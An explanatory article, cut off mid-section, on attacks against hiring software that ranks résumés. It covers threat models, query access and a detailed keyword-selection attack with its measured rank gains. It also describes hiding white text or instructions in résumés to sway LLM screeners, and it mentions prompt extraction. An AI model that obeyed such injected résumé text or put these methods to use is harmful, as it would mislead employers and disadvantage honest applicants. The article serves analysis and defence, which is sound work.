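# Attacks on hiring algorithms that rank applicants: what an attacker can do with full knowledge, limited queries or no access

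## How does a hiring system rank applicants, and what counts as an attack?

Employers who receive more applications than their staff can read often use software that compares each résumé with the job description and sorts applicants by how well they match. Recruiters start at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom. Since the order depends on text that applicants write, an applicant can try to move up by changing that text. In *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021) measured how much this affects the ranking by adding words to real résumés and ranking them again. They coined the term "rank attack" for a change to one's own document meant to raise its position in a ranking.

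The vocabulary comes from computer security, where researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. For a hiring system, much of the threat model follows from how the software ranks applications.

### From a file to a place on the list

The applicant usually uploads a PDF or a word-processor file. A parser extracts the text, and most later steps use this text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes white text on a white background and one-point type, both of which a parser picks up and a human reader misses.

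Some employers filter applicants before ranking them. In its *Key findings*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country. Better wording in a résumé does not help an applicant who fails one of these questions.

The software then turns each document into numbers it can compare. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) does this by counting words. A word's weight in a document is how often it appears there multiplied by a factor that shrinks as more documents in the collection contain it. In a common version, the factor is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. If all 100 résumés in a collection contain "experience", the factor is log 1, so the word's weight is zero. If only four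 contain "Kubernetes", a tool for running software across many machines, the factor is the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.2. The method ignores word order and meaning, so it treats "nurse" as no more similar to "carer" than to "welder".

An embedding is also a list of numbers that represents a text, but a neural network produces it, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Samadi and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns any text into 512 numbers. Newer embedding models take more context into account. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used one based on the language model Qwen2 to build a test set of job applications by matching LinkedIn profiles to job advertisements. They instructed the model to match on skills, experience and qualifications.

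With either representation, the usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. For a résumé *r* and a job description *j*:

$$\cos(r, j) = \frac{r \cdot j}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert j \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so pasting the résumé in twice doubles every word count but doesn't change the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and with TF-IDF a score of 0 means the texts share no weighted words.

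As a simple example of the arithmetic, suppose the job description gives a weight of 3 to "Python", 2 to "statistics" and 0 to "sales", and three people apply.

| Résumé | Weights (Python, statistics, sales) | Cosine similarity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3, 0 | 0.79 | 2 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 0.59 | 3 |
| C after adding "statistics" | 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 2 |

C lists everything that A lists but scores lower, because the sales experience turns C's vector away from the job's vector. C could therefore also rise in the ranking by deleting the sales experience.

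An LLM ranker gives a large language model the job description and the résumés as text and asks it to score or order the résumés, instead of comparing vectors. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave a model ten résumés at a time and asked for a strict ranking from best to worst.

Once every résumé has a score, the software sorts the pool (the résumés submitted for one job) by score. The employer then applies a cutoff, the rank or score below which applicants get no further consideration. The ICO's guide for applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), warns that a system may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it.

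Real products are more complicated than this chain. Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed recruitment systems in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* and found that production systems have added neural models and language models but kept keyword search, hard filters and human review. A résumé may have to pass a keyword search before a language model processes it, and wording that helps at one stage may be useless at the next.

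### How many employers use such systems

Surveys disagree widely on how many organisations use AI in hiring, mostly because they ask different people about different things. The most useful figures come from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 27% of organisations used AI for recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. Use anywhere in human resources was 60% among extra-large organisations and 33% among small ones.

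Companies that sell to the hiring market report higher figures. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools. In the poll, 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, which includes writing the advertisement and booking the interview. Hirevue, which sells hiring software, surveyed over 3,100 hiring managers for its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), which puts the figure for AI résumé screening at 43%.

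None of these figures measures how many employers use software to rank applicants. SHRM's 27% overcounts them by including employers that use AI only to schedule interviews, but it may also leave out older keyword scoring that respondents don't think of as AI. Counting applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers store and process applications, would not be a better guide, since an employer can use one without ranking anyone.

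The ICO looked at fewer employers in more detail. According to the *Introduction* to its findings, it contacted 37 employers that it already suspected of using automated tools, and judged that 16 of them were probably making decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement. Because of how the ICO chose these employers, the proportion can't be applied to employers in general. But it suggests that software sometimes makes the final decision even where the employer believes otherwise, since most of the employers had told the ICO that their tools probably fell outside the rules on automated decisions.

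Automated ranking is probably still a minority practice among employers. The share of applications it ranks is likely to be higher than the share of employers using it, because large organisations use AI most and attract the most applicants. Its use is also likely to grow. In a survey by Britain's Institute of Student Employers, which the ICO cites, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

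### Why a ranking is a different target from a classifier

Most research on adversarial text concerns classifiers, programs that sort each input into a category such as spam or not spam. Some résumé screeners are classifiers too. Mu and colleagues had language models label each résumé as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and counted an attack as successful if it raised the label, regardless of who else applied.

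In a ranking it makes all the difference. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, point out that a job opening goes to one candidate however much all the candidates improve. The natural measure of success is therefore rank gain, the number of places a résumé moves up after a change:

$$\text{rank gain} = \text{rank before} - \text{rank after}$$

A résumé that rises from 40th to 24th in a pool of 100 has a rank gain of 16. The 16 applicants it passes each drop one place, so the gains and losses across the pool add up to zero. A language model can rank the same résumés differently from one run to the next, so researchers average over repeated runs. Baxi and colleagues ran each of their single-attacker tests 100 times and also recorded the success rate, the share of runs in which the altered résumé rose at all.

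How many places an applicant gains from a higher score depends on the other applicants' scores. In the toy case above, C's score rose by 0.21 and C gained one place. C stayed last for nearly all of that rise, until its score passed B's 0.79. In a larger pool with fifty résumés bunched between 0.78 and 0.80, a rise of 0.02 could move an applicant up fifty places. An applicant who cannot see the other résumés cannot know which situation applies.

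The cutoff also matters. Moving from 90th to 60th is a large gain in rank, but it doesn't help an applicant if the employer interviews only ten people. Some researchers therefore count only entry into the top few. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which studies language models that rank product listings and web pages, defines success as the attacker's listing reaching the top *k* positions. If the employer instead sets a minimum score, the system behaves more like a classifier, because each résumé passes or fails by itself and applicants compete only later, for the interview slots.

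Competition also makes a trick less useful as more applicants adopt it. When Baxi and colleagues added self-promotional text to an increasing number of ten equally qualified résumés, the gains shrank, and with one of their two models the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the résumés carried the text. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model of admissions. If effort is equally hard for all applicants, then once everyone has adjusted to everyone else's effort, each has the same chance of admission as before anyone made an effort. When one group has fewer resources than another, the same competition widens the gap between them unless the institution designs its rewards carefully.

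### Who might attack, and what for

Research on image search describes attacks with goals other than the obvious one of promoting oneself. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) showed that small changes to images can raise or lower chosen candidate images in the results. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) targeted the order within a chosen group, so that five products at the top of a page stay there but swap places. The attack altered only the query image, not the products, and worked against the image search of a large online retailer.

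In hiring, the job description takes the place of the query, and it belongs to the employer. So each goal tends to go with a different attacker:

- An applicant controls one document. That is enough for self-promotion, which pushes down whoever the applicant passes, but it gives no handle on a particular rival.
- A recruiter can reword the job description or change a filter, and so could reorder a shortlist to favour a friend or sink a rival without touching a résumé.
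- An employee of the software vendor could alter the scoring itself, for every employer that uses the product.
- An outsider with no application at all could tamper with the public text from which an embedding model learns. Samadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such poisoning changed what words mean to the model, and they set it apart from their own attack.

Nearly all the research on résumés concerns the applicant, who has the weakest position of the four and the most obvious motive. Applicants with the same goal can differ in how much they know about the ranker and whether they can test anything on it.

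### Where tailoring ends and attack begins

Applicants can change their résumés in ways that range from ordinary to plainly deceptive. Someone who has "looked after the customer database" might write "SQL administration" because the advertisement uses those words and the description is true. Other applicants make false claims. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, cites survey evidence that most applicants admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack. Applicants can go further by hiding text in the résumé. Zhang and colleagues distinguish data injection, such as an invisible list of skills that software will match against the job, from instruction injection, in which the text instructs the language model how to judge the applicant.

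The scale mixes two separate properties, whether a statement is true and whether a person can see it. A hidden list of skills may be accurate, and a visible job title may be invented. Researchers also define attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues study text that the applicant hides from human readers. Baxi and colleagues count even a single sentence of bare praise as prompt injection, reasoning that it adds no qualification and aims to sway the model, although many honest cover letters contain such a sentence.

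Samadi and colleagues count more innocent behaviour as an attack than almost anyone else does. Their attacker may add only keywords that fit skills they really have. Career advisers recommend much the same thing, and the paper cites a guide by the job site Indeed on tailoring a résumé to a job description as evidence that the practice is well known. In an interview with the university's news service (Booth, 2022, *Keywords can hack the hiring process*), Nilizadeh called the method "a kind of hack" and said the idea came from seeing friends miss out on jobs and second interviews. Hong Jiang, the head of the department, suggested in the same article that applicants and employers might both use it as a tool.

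Both descriptions can be right. A security researcher calls an input an attack if someone crafted it to move the output in their favour, without implying blame, while the adviser is asking whether the applicant did anything wrong. The practical question is whether the higher rank is a mistake. If the applicant really does administer databases, and the old résumé scored badly only because it used other words, the new rank may be more accurate. The fault was then in the ranker, which measured vocabulary, and the employer's remedy is to improve it, not to penalise the applicant for following public advice. If the applicant invents a skill or hides an instruction in the résumé, the rank rises while their fitness for the job stays the same, so the employer has a reason to look for the text and object to it.

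Samadi and colleagues describe an attacker who picks truthful keywords, but their procedure automatically adds up to fifty of the highest-scoring words from the job description without checking them against the applicant's experience. An honest applicant would have to leave some of those words out, and would probably gain less than the published averages.

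## What do white-box, gray-box and black-box access mean for a ranking?

Researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the system they attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes definitions for machine learning in its taxonomy AI 100-2e2025, last revised in March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define three levels of knowledge:

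- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture (how the model is built) and its hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training).
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, but they know nothing else about it.
- A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training (also called weights). Or they might know only how the system turns raw input into numbers, as an applicant would who had heard that an employer uses TF-IDF.

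The taxonomy treats an attacker's capabilities as a separate dimension. It lists six for predictive systems, including query access (submitting inputs and receiving the model's predictions) and control of the data that the trained model processes. For generative systems such as LLM rankers, the capability that corresponds to data control is "resource control", which means changing a document that the model will read while running.

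Every applicant has this kind of control over one document, their own résumé. That control doesn't give them query access, because they can upload a résumé and never learn its score.

Not everyone separates the two dimensions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box access" to mean query access. That definition excludes an applicant who can't query the system, but NIST's includes them. Such an applicant is a no-query attacker, which Zhang and colleagues call "no-box" when reviewing earlier attacks.

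Knowledge can also make query access unnecessary. An attacker who has the whole system can run a copy on their own computer and test as many drafts as they like without the employer noticing.

### Why study an attacker with full knowledge?

Hardly any applicants have white-box access to an employer's ranking software. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that such access is a very strong assumption, but they analyse white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. If an attacker with full knowledge gains little even from the best possible attack, an attacker who can make the same changes but knows less can't gain more.

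Researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. The taxonomy cites one study in which researchers got past 13 defences by designing an attack for each. NIST therefore assumes that a white-box attacker also knows which defences are in place. If an employer's defence works only while applicants haven't heard of it, it could fail as soon as someone describes it online.

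A white-box experiment tests one attack method, and a better method may exist, so the result may understate the worst case. A small rank gain may therefore only mean that the attack was weak, although a large gain does show that the ranker is weak.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the habit of assuming full access has done harm. This assumption isolates the model from the system around it, so a defence counts only if it makes the model itself nearly perfect. Passwords, monitoring and limits on use don't count, even though they might stop a real attacker earlier.

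Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has white-box access to the detection model and makes a series of innocent-looking requests to hide an improper one. But the model evaluates each request against a week of access logs, which hold about 82,500 requests on average. The original experiment also tested an attacker who knew 30% of the logs, or nearly 25,000 requests. By the critics' estimate, a doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140 requests. Anyone with access to both the model and the logs would probably be technical staff, and could bypass the detector.

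The same objection applies to hiring. Someone with access to a vendor's ranking code may be able to change the ranks directly instead of choosing keywords. White-box results still help an employer decide whether to trust a ranker, but they are poor evidence of what applicants are doing.

The assumption of white-box access is less far-fetched for a component that is public. Samadi and colleagues attacked a ranker built on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a public pretrained model. An applicant who learned that an employer used this encoder could download the same weights.

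### What is there to know about a hiring system?

NIST wrote its definition of full knowledge for machine learning in general, so it doesn't mention the other résumés in the pool. For a hiring system, there are at least seven things an attacker might know.

| Item | What it determines | What someone who knows it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Which text reaches the ranker | How the ranker scores that text |
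| Representation or model | The method that turns text into a score or an order | The weights, if the vendor keeps them private |
| Weights | The exact output for a given input | The prompt, and what the parser does to the file |
| Prompt | What the employer asks an LLM ranker to judge | Which model receives the prompt |
| Job description | What the software compares each résumé with | Everything about the software |
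| Other résumés | How many places a given score is worth | How the software scores them |
| Cutoff | How high a résumé has to come | How to get there |

Applicants nearly always have the job description, since the employer publishes it. They may not have the version the software uses, because a recruiter may add criteria that the advertisement leaves out.

Someone can know a ranking method completely and still not know the weights it uses. The TF-IDF formula, for example, is public, but if the software counts words over the pool, only someone who has the pool can calculate the exact weights. In the earlier example, "Kubernetes" had a factor of about 3.2 because four of the 100 résumés contained it. An applicant who guessed ten would use 2.3 and might choose a different keyword.

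The Universal Sentence Encoder doesn't have this problem, because a text's embedding is the same whatever else is in the pool. Samadi and colleagues can therefore say that their white-box attacker needs no knowledge of the other résumés. The attacker can calculate their own score exactly, and raising it never lowers their rank as long as the other scores stay fixed.

A white-box attacker who hasn't seen the other applicants' résumés still can't calculate their own rank. In the three-person example in the previous section, applicant C could calculate the new score in advance, but only someone who had seen B's résumé would know that it was enough for second place. The attacker knows which words help but not how many are enough, which matters if each extra keyword makes the résumé look stranger to a recruiter.

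An LLM ranker may not give each applicant a separate score. Baxi and colleagues had the model read ten résumés together and return an order, so an attacker with the model, the weights and the prompt would still need the other nine résumés to reproduce the result. Knowing the model's name may also help an attacker more if its weights are public. Of the two models Baxi and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V3.2 is open, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, but GPT-4o-mini's weights are private. Neither name reveals the employer's prompt. NIST's taxonomy describes "prompt extraction", in which an attacker gets a model to disclose its instructions, but the attacker has to see the model's answers, and applicants usually don't.

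An attacker who can't see the applicant pool may still have similar data. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by how much "auxiliary data" the attacker has and how closely it matches the target model's training data. They found no attacks that assumed the attacker had plenty of data that only partly matched, although they thought this might be the most relevant case in practice.

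It is probably the usual case in hiring too. Samadi and colleagues collected their 100 résumés from public sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub and personal websites, and an applicant could do the same. Scoring those résumés would give a rough idea of the competition, though people who post résumés publicly may differ from those who apply for a particular job.

### How many queries, and what does each one return?

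Two attackers with query access can both test résumés but differ in how many tests they get, what feedback each test returns, whether the applicant pool stays fixed between tests, and whether a failed test carries a penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues dealt with the number of queries and the feedback. They thought the usual black-box assumption, in which the attacker sees the classifier's full output for as many inputs as they like, was too generous for most commercial systems. They defined three restricted settings, each with an example from a real service:

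- In the query-limited setting, the attacker can make only so many queries, because of time or money. An image-checking service run by the company Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack that needed a million queries would have cost about $2,400.
- In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. Google's Cloud Vision service worked this way, and its scores weren't even probabilities.
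- In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the top labels in order but no scores. Google Photos, for example, tags a user's pictures without saying how confident it is.

The researchers then attacked a standard image classifier in each setting, trying to make it assign a particular wrong label to a picture. In the two settings with reduced feedback, they used the hardest version, in which the attacker sees only the top label.

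| Setting | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query-limited, all probabilities visible | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information, top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only, top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack needs so many queries because the attacker has to estimate a substitute for the missing score. The attacker adds random noise to the picture many times and checks how often the model still returns the wrong label. If the label rarely changes, the picture is further from the boundary between the two labels than if it changes often. Each estimate takes a batch of queries, and the attack needs many estimates.

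These figures don't apply to résumés. The attackers adjusted thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, while an applicant chooses among a few dozen words. Methods have also improved since 2018, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But with résumés too, an attacker who learns less from each answer probably needs more answers.

More access helps an attacker only if they can use the extra information. Suya and colleagues built an attack for the case where the attacker sees the top label and its confidence score, and it beat the best existing attack for that case. But an attack that used only the label mostly did even better. They took this as a sign that researchers had neglected the case where the attacker also sees the score.

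For text rankers, *PRADA* (2022) similarly distinguishes score-based attackers, who see each document's relevance score, from decision-based attackers, who see only positions in part of the list. A hiring system could return a score, a rank, the top of the list, or only an accept/reject decision. The score changes with every useful word. The rank changes only when the résumé passes another applicant's, so applicant C would have seen no change in rank during most of the rise in their score. An accept/reject decision changes only when the résumé crosses the cutoff.

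### What gets harder when the output is a ranking?

Zhou and colleagues, in their 2021 attack on the order of products in image search, list four obstacles that a black-box attacker faces with a ranking:

- The attacker has no gradients. A gradient describes how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and calculating it requires the model's architecture and parameters.
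- Real ranking services rarely show similarity scores.
- The service returns only the top *N* results. The paper calls *N* the "visible range".
- The query budget is limited, since a burst of queries can look like an attempt to overload the service.

They replaced the missing scores with one based on pairs of products. The attacker chooses a target order and compares it with the list that comes back. Each pair in the right order earns +1, and each pair in the wrong order, or with a product missing from the list, earns −1. The attacker can then try to raise the average. Suppose the target order is A, B, C and the visible list has A above C, with B missing. Only the A–C pair earns +1, so the average is −1/3.

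Lacking gradients is a less serious obstacle for an applicant than for someone attacking an image model, because text changes a word at a time. Even the white-box attack by Samadi and colleagues uses no gradients. It tries words and recalculates the similarity, so an attacker who could get scores from queries could do much the same without knowing the model.

Truncated lists are a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker would pick products already in the top *N*, so the first query would return something to work with. An applicant in 60th place who can see only the top ten can't tell if a change moves them up to 40th or even 11th. They could make several good changes in a row and conclude that none had worked.

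Whether the pool stays fixed also affects what an attacker can learn. Samadi and colleagues assume a fixed pool, but new applications keep arriving while a vacancy is open. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) tested attacks on text rankers while the collection of documents changed. Adding documents lowered the success rate of every attack because competition increased, while removing documents helped most attacks succeed more often. The paper notes that retraining an attack from scratch after every update could require too many resources.

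A changing pool also makes the feedback harder to interpret. If an applicant drops from 40th to 43rd after an edit, the edit may have hurt, or three stronger candidates may have applied. Resubmitting the unedited résumé would help tell these apart, but would use another query. An LLM ranker's results can also vary between runs, which adds uncertainty. Scores from an embedding model avoid both problems.

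### What does a failed query cost?

Most research on black-box attacks counts queries and treats them all alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that real systems punish some queries more than others. Their example is a social network that filters indecent pictures. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but each upload that the filter flags may bring the attacker closer to losing the account. They propose this measure of cost:

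$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of each query, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries the system flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flagged query.

By this measure, existing attacks did poorly, because the system flagged at least half of their queries. The researchers designed versions that triggered the filter less often, but some needed far more queries overall. One version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, so it would help an attacker only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for them as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that an attacker can tune to any such ratio.

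An attacker who tests a hiring algorithm with a real application risks being rejected by the employer. If a rejection rules the applicant out for that job, they have only one attempt, even if the website accepts more uploads. Testing on a copy of the ranker carries no such risk. So when a study reports that an attack needs 50 queries, it also matters whether the attacker sends them to the employer's system or to a copy.

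### Two studies that mean different things by "black-box"

Samadi and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the recruitment process but has limited access to the algorithm and can test some résumés on it. They treat the ranker as an oracle that takes a résumé and returns either an accept/reject decision or the résumé's rank in the pool. The attacker keeps editing until the résumé is accepted or ranks higher. In their threat model, they don't specify how many tests "limited" access allows, and a rejection carries no penalty.

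Their ranking experiment also gave this attacker knowledge that the threat model doesn't give it. The attack trains a neural network to predict useful keywords, and the researchers prepared its training examples with their white-box method.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied résumés held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ, describe a scenario they call realistic, in which the applicant has much less access. The applicant fully controls the PDF, including the position, size and colour of the text, and knows in general terms that employers screen with software. They don't know the system's architecture, its prompts or how its parser works, and they can't observe or query it.

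Both applicants are black-box attackers under NIST's definition, but the one in the 2021 study can try a keyword, check the rank, and keep the word or drop it. The one in the hireEZ study has to write something in advance that might work on any system, such as a hidden list of skills, and never finds out whether it helped.

Threat models also differ in whether the edits must be truthful. Samadi and colleagues require it, while the attacker described by Mu and colleagues wants a higher ranking "regardless of their actual qualifications".

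The queries a researcher runs to measure an attack are separate from those an attacker needs to carry it out. Baxi and colleagues ran their models hundreds of times, but only to measure the effect of two fixed sentences, and they never used the results to improve the wording. An applicant could have copied either sentence into a résumé without testing anything, so the experiment tests an attack that needs no queries.

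The table below lists the access levels for a hiring system. In each row, the attacker has the job description but not the other applicants' résumés, unless otherwise noted.

| Access level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker sees before the real application | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The parser, the model, its weights and any prompt | The exact score of any draft, if the system scores résumés one at a time; the rank only with the pool as well | Comparing wordings privately, as in the white-box attack by Samadi and colleagues |
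| Gray-box | Some parts, such as the model but not the prompt | Results from a similar system that the attacker runs | Testing on a stand-in, with results that may not carry over |
| Black-box with scores | Nothing about the internals | A score for each test | Trying words one at a time and keeping those that raise the score |
| Black-box with ranks | Nothing about the internals | A position for each test, or nothing if the résumé falls outside the visible range | Searching with coarser feedback, which a changing pool can distort |
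| Black-box with accept/reject | Nothing about the internals | A yes or no for each test | Editing until the answer changes, with no sign of progress before then |
| No-query | At most, that the employer probably uses screening software | Nothing | Edits written in advance, as in the threat model of Zhang and colleagues |

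## What can an applicant do who knows the algorithm?

An applicant who knows how an employer's software scores résumés can run the same scoring at home to compare drafts before applying. Samadi (2020) first developed a procedure for this in a master's thesis, which led to the 2021 study. The attacker knows whether the software turns text into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder or with TF-IDF, and that it ranks résumés by cosine similarity to the job description.

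Samadi and colleagues point out that not every word raises a résumé's score. The attack therefore looks for the words that raise it most, rather than copying every word of the job description that is true of the applicant.

### How the attack chooses keywords

The procedure has three phases.

1. **Find the words that matter most in the job description.** The attacker removes stop words, such as "the" and "of", and computes the job description's vector. They then delete one word, compute the vector again, and measure the cosine similarity between the full version and the shortened one. If the similarity drops a lot, the word was important. The attacker repeats this for every word and keeps the 50 that cause the largest drops.
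2. **Find which of those words help this résumé.** The attacker adds one of the 50 words to their own résumé, measures its similarity to the job description, and takes the word out again. After trying all 50, they sort the words by the score each one produced.
3. **Add the best ones.** The attacker works down the sorted list and adds as many words as they want, leaving out any that would be untrue. The researchers' own experiments skipped this last check.

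To look for phrases, the attacker deletes two or three neighbouring words at a time in the first phase and adds the same pairs or triples in the second.

With TF-IDF, there is a shortcut for the first phase. If a word has weight $w_i$ and the job description's vector has length $\lVert w \rVert$, deleting the word leaves a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}}$$

The word with the largest weight therefore always causes the largest drop, and an attacker who has the list of weights can read the order of the words from it. The encoder has no such list, because none of its 512 numbers belongs to a particular word. The attacker can only learn how much a word matters by deleting it and looking at the result.

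The second phase scores each word separately, so the scores don't account for words whose effects overlap. "Docker" and "containers" might both score well alone, but the second may add little once the first is in the résumé. An attacker willing to spend more time could rescore the remaining words after each addition.

### An example with word counts

Suppose a job description consists of the words "python", "sql" and "docker", and an applicant's résumé consists of "python", "teaching" and "budgeting". For simplicity, assume the ranker counts words and weights them equally.

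| Change to the résumé | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / √(3 × 3) | 0.33 |
| Add "leadership" | 1 / √(3 × 4) | 0.29 |
| Add "python" again | 2 / √(3 × 6) | 0.47 |
| Add "sql" | 2 / √(3 × 4) | 0.58 |
| Add "sql" and "docker" | 3 / √(3 × 5) | 0.77 |

The first phase can't distinguish the three words in the job description, since deleting any of them causes the same drop. The second phase can, and it ranks "python" last because the résumé already contains the word and repeating it raises the score less than adding a new word would. Even a thousand repetitions of "python" would leave the score just short of the 0.58 reached by adding "sql" once.

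If a rival has a score of 0.60, adding "sql" raises the applicant's score to 0.58 but doesn't improve their rank. The applicant passes the rival only after adding "docker" as well. An applicant who has never used Docker would have to either lie about it or stay behind the rival.

### What the experiment found

Samadi and colleagues tested the attack on 100 computer-science résumés. A third of the applicants had a bachelor's degree, a third a master's and a third a doctorate. About half were women, and experience ranged from entry level to senior. The researchers collected over 10,000 computer-science job advertisements from the site Indeed and chose 50 at random.

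For each job, the researchers ranked all 100 résumés, altered one, and ranked them again. For each of the 5,000 combinations of résumé and job, they tried adding 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 items. The items were single words in one set of tests, word pairs in another and word triples in a third. The other 99 résumés never changed, so the results show what one attacker gains when nobody else attacks.

With the encoder, résumés moved up 16 places on average. Every résumé moved up on average across the 50 jobs, more than 65 gained over ten places, and about six gained 28. With TF-IDF, the average gain was about 25 places, and more than 85 résumés gained over ten. Booth's article for the university's news service reported an average improvement of "at least 16 spots", but many résumés gained less than that.

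The study doesn't specify which settings these two averages cover. They are probably averages over every number and type of item, because the gains in some settings were much larger:

| Ranker | Items added | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 10 | 12 places | 21 places | 25 places |
| Encoder | 20 | 18 places | 29 places | 33 places |
| TF-IDF | 10 | 48 places | 32 places | 37 places |

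TF-IDF is easier to attack than the encoder. With ten single words on each, the gain on TF-IDF was four times as large. Samadi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the last two rows, but their comparison understates the difference because it uses 20 items on the encoder and only 10 on TF-IDF.

A gain of 48 places is close to the maximum. The average résumé in a pool of 100 starts between 50th and 51st, so the average gain would be only 49.5 even if every attacker reached first place. Ten well-chosen words therefore lifted the average attacker to between second and third place on TF-IDF. On the encoder, ten words lifted them only to between 38th and 39th. If the employer interviewed ten people, the TF-IDF attack would get almost any of these applicants an interview, but the average attacker on the encoder would still miss out.

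All the applicants and jobs were in computer science, so the résumés probably had similar scores. The same keywords would move a résumé up fewer places in a more varied pool of applicants.

### Why did phrases help with one ranker and not the other?

Samadi and colleagues think phrases did better on the encoder because it takes word order and context into account. A phrase such as "distributed database design" can bring a résumé closer to the job description than the same three words scattered in a list.

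Part of the advantage arises because phrases contain more words. Ten triples add 30 words to a résumé, while ten single words add only 10. Comparing ten pairs with 20 single words is fairer, since both add 20 words. The pairs gained 21 places and the single words 18, a much smaller difference than when ten phrases are compared with ten single words.

TF-IDF ignores word order, so a pair is worth no more than its two words separately. That explains why phrases had no advantage over single words, but not why they did worse, even though ten pairs contain twice as many words as ten single words. They probably did worse because the phrase search picks overlapping phrases. If a job description mentions a "senior Kubernetes engineer", then "senior Kubernetes" and "Kubernetes engineer" both score well because both contain the rare word. Adding both gives the résumé "Kubernetes" twice plus two common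 words, and repeating a word helps less than adding a new one. Triples may have done better than pairs because they add more new words despite the overlap.

More phrases didn't always help on the encoder, where 20 pairs gained about 30 places and 50 pairs about 28. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that there may be an optimal number, but the design of the attack could also explain it. The first phase passes on exactly 50 pairs, so an attacker who adds 50 includes even those the second phase ranked lowest. The difference is only about two places, and on TF-IDF the gains kept rising with the number of items.

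### Which methods does matching software use now?

The Universal Sentence Encoder dates from 2018, and better embedding models have since replaced it for most purposes. According to *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), matching has moved from keyword filters and synonym lists to embeddings, then to systems that combine embeddings with word matching.

Word matching is still used partly because embeddings don't always beat it. *ConFit v2* (2025) compared methods of ranking résumés for jobs, using data from a hiring company. It scored them by nDCG@10, which is higher when suitable candidates appear nearer the top of the first ten and reaches 100 for a perfect order. BM25, a word-matching formula descended from TF-IDF, scored 27, ahead of the general-purpose embedding models E5 (22) and Jina (11). OpenAI's large embedding model scored 39, and Jina reached 34 after training on résumés and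 jobs.

An applicant who faces a hybrid system has to do well on both parts. Exact words from the job description probably help with both, since embedding models also give literal matches higher scores. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on embedding models built for search by comparing the scores of paired documents that differed in one respect. A document that spelled a name exactly as the query did scored higher than one that used an alternative spelling. Documents also scored higher when they repeated the name, mentioned it early or were shorter. When a document combined several of these features but didn't answer the question, the document with the answer outscored it less than 10% of the time.

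The preference for short documents might be another reason 50 pairs did no better than 20 in the 2021 study. But Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test the Universal Sentence Encoder, so this is a guess.

### Do keywords still work on newer models?

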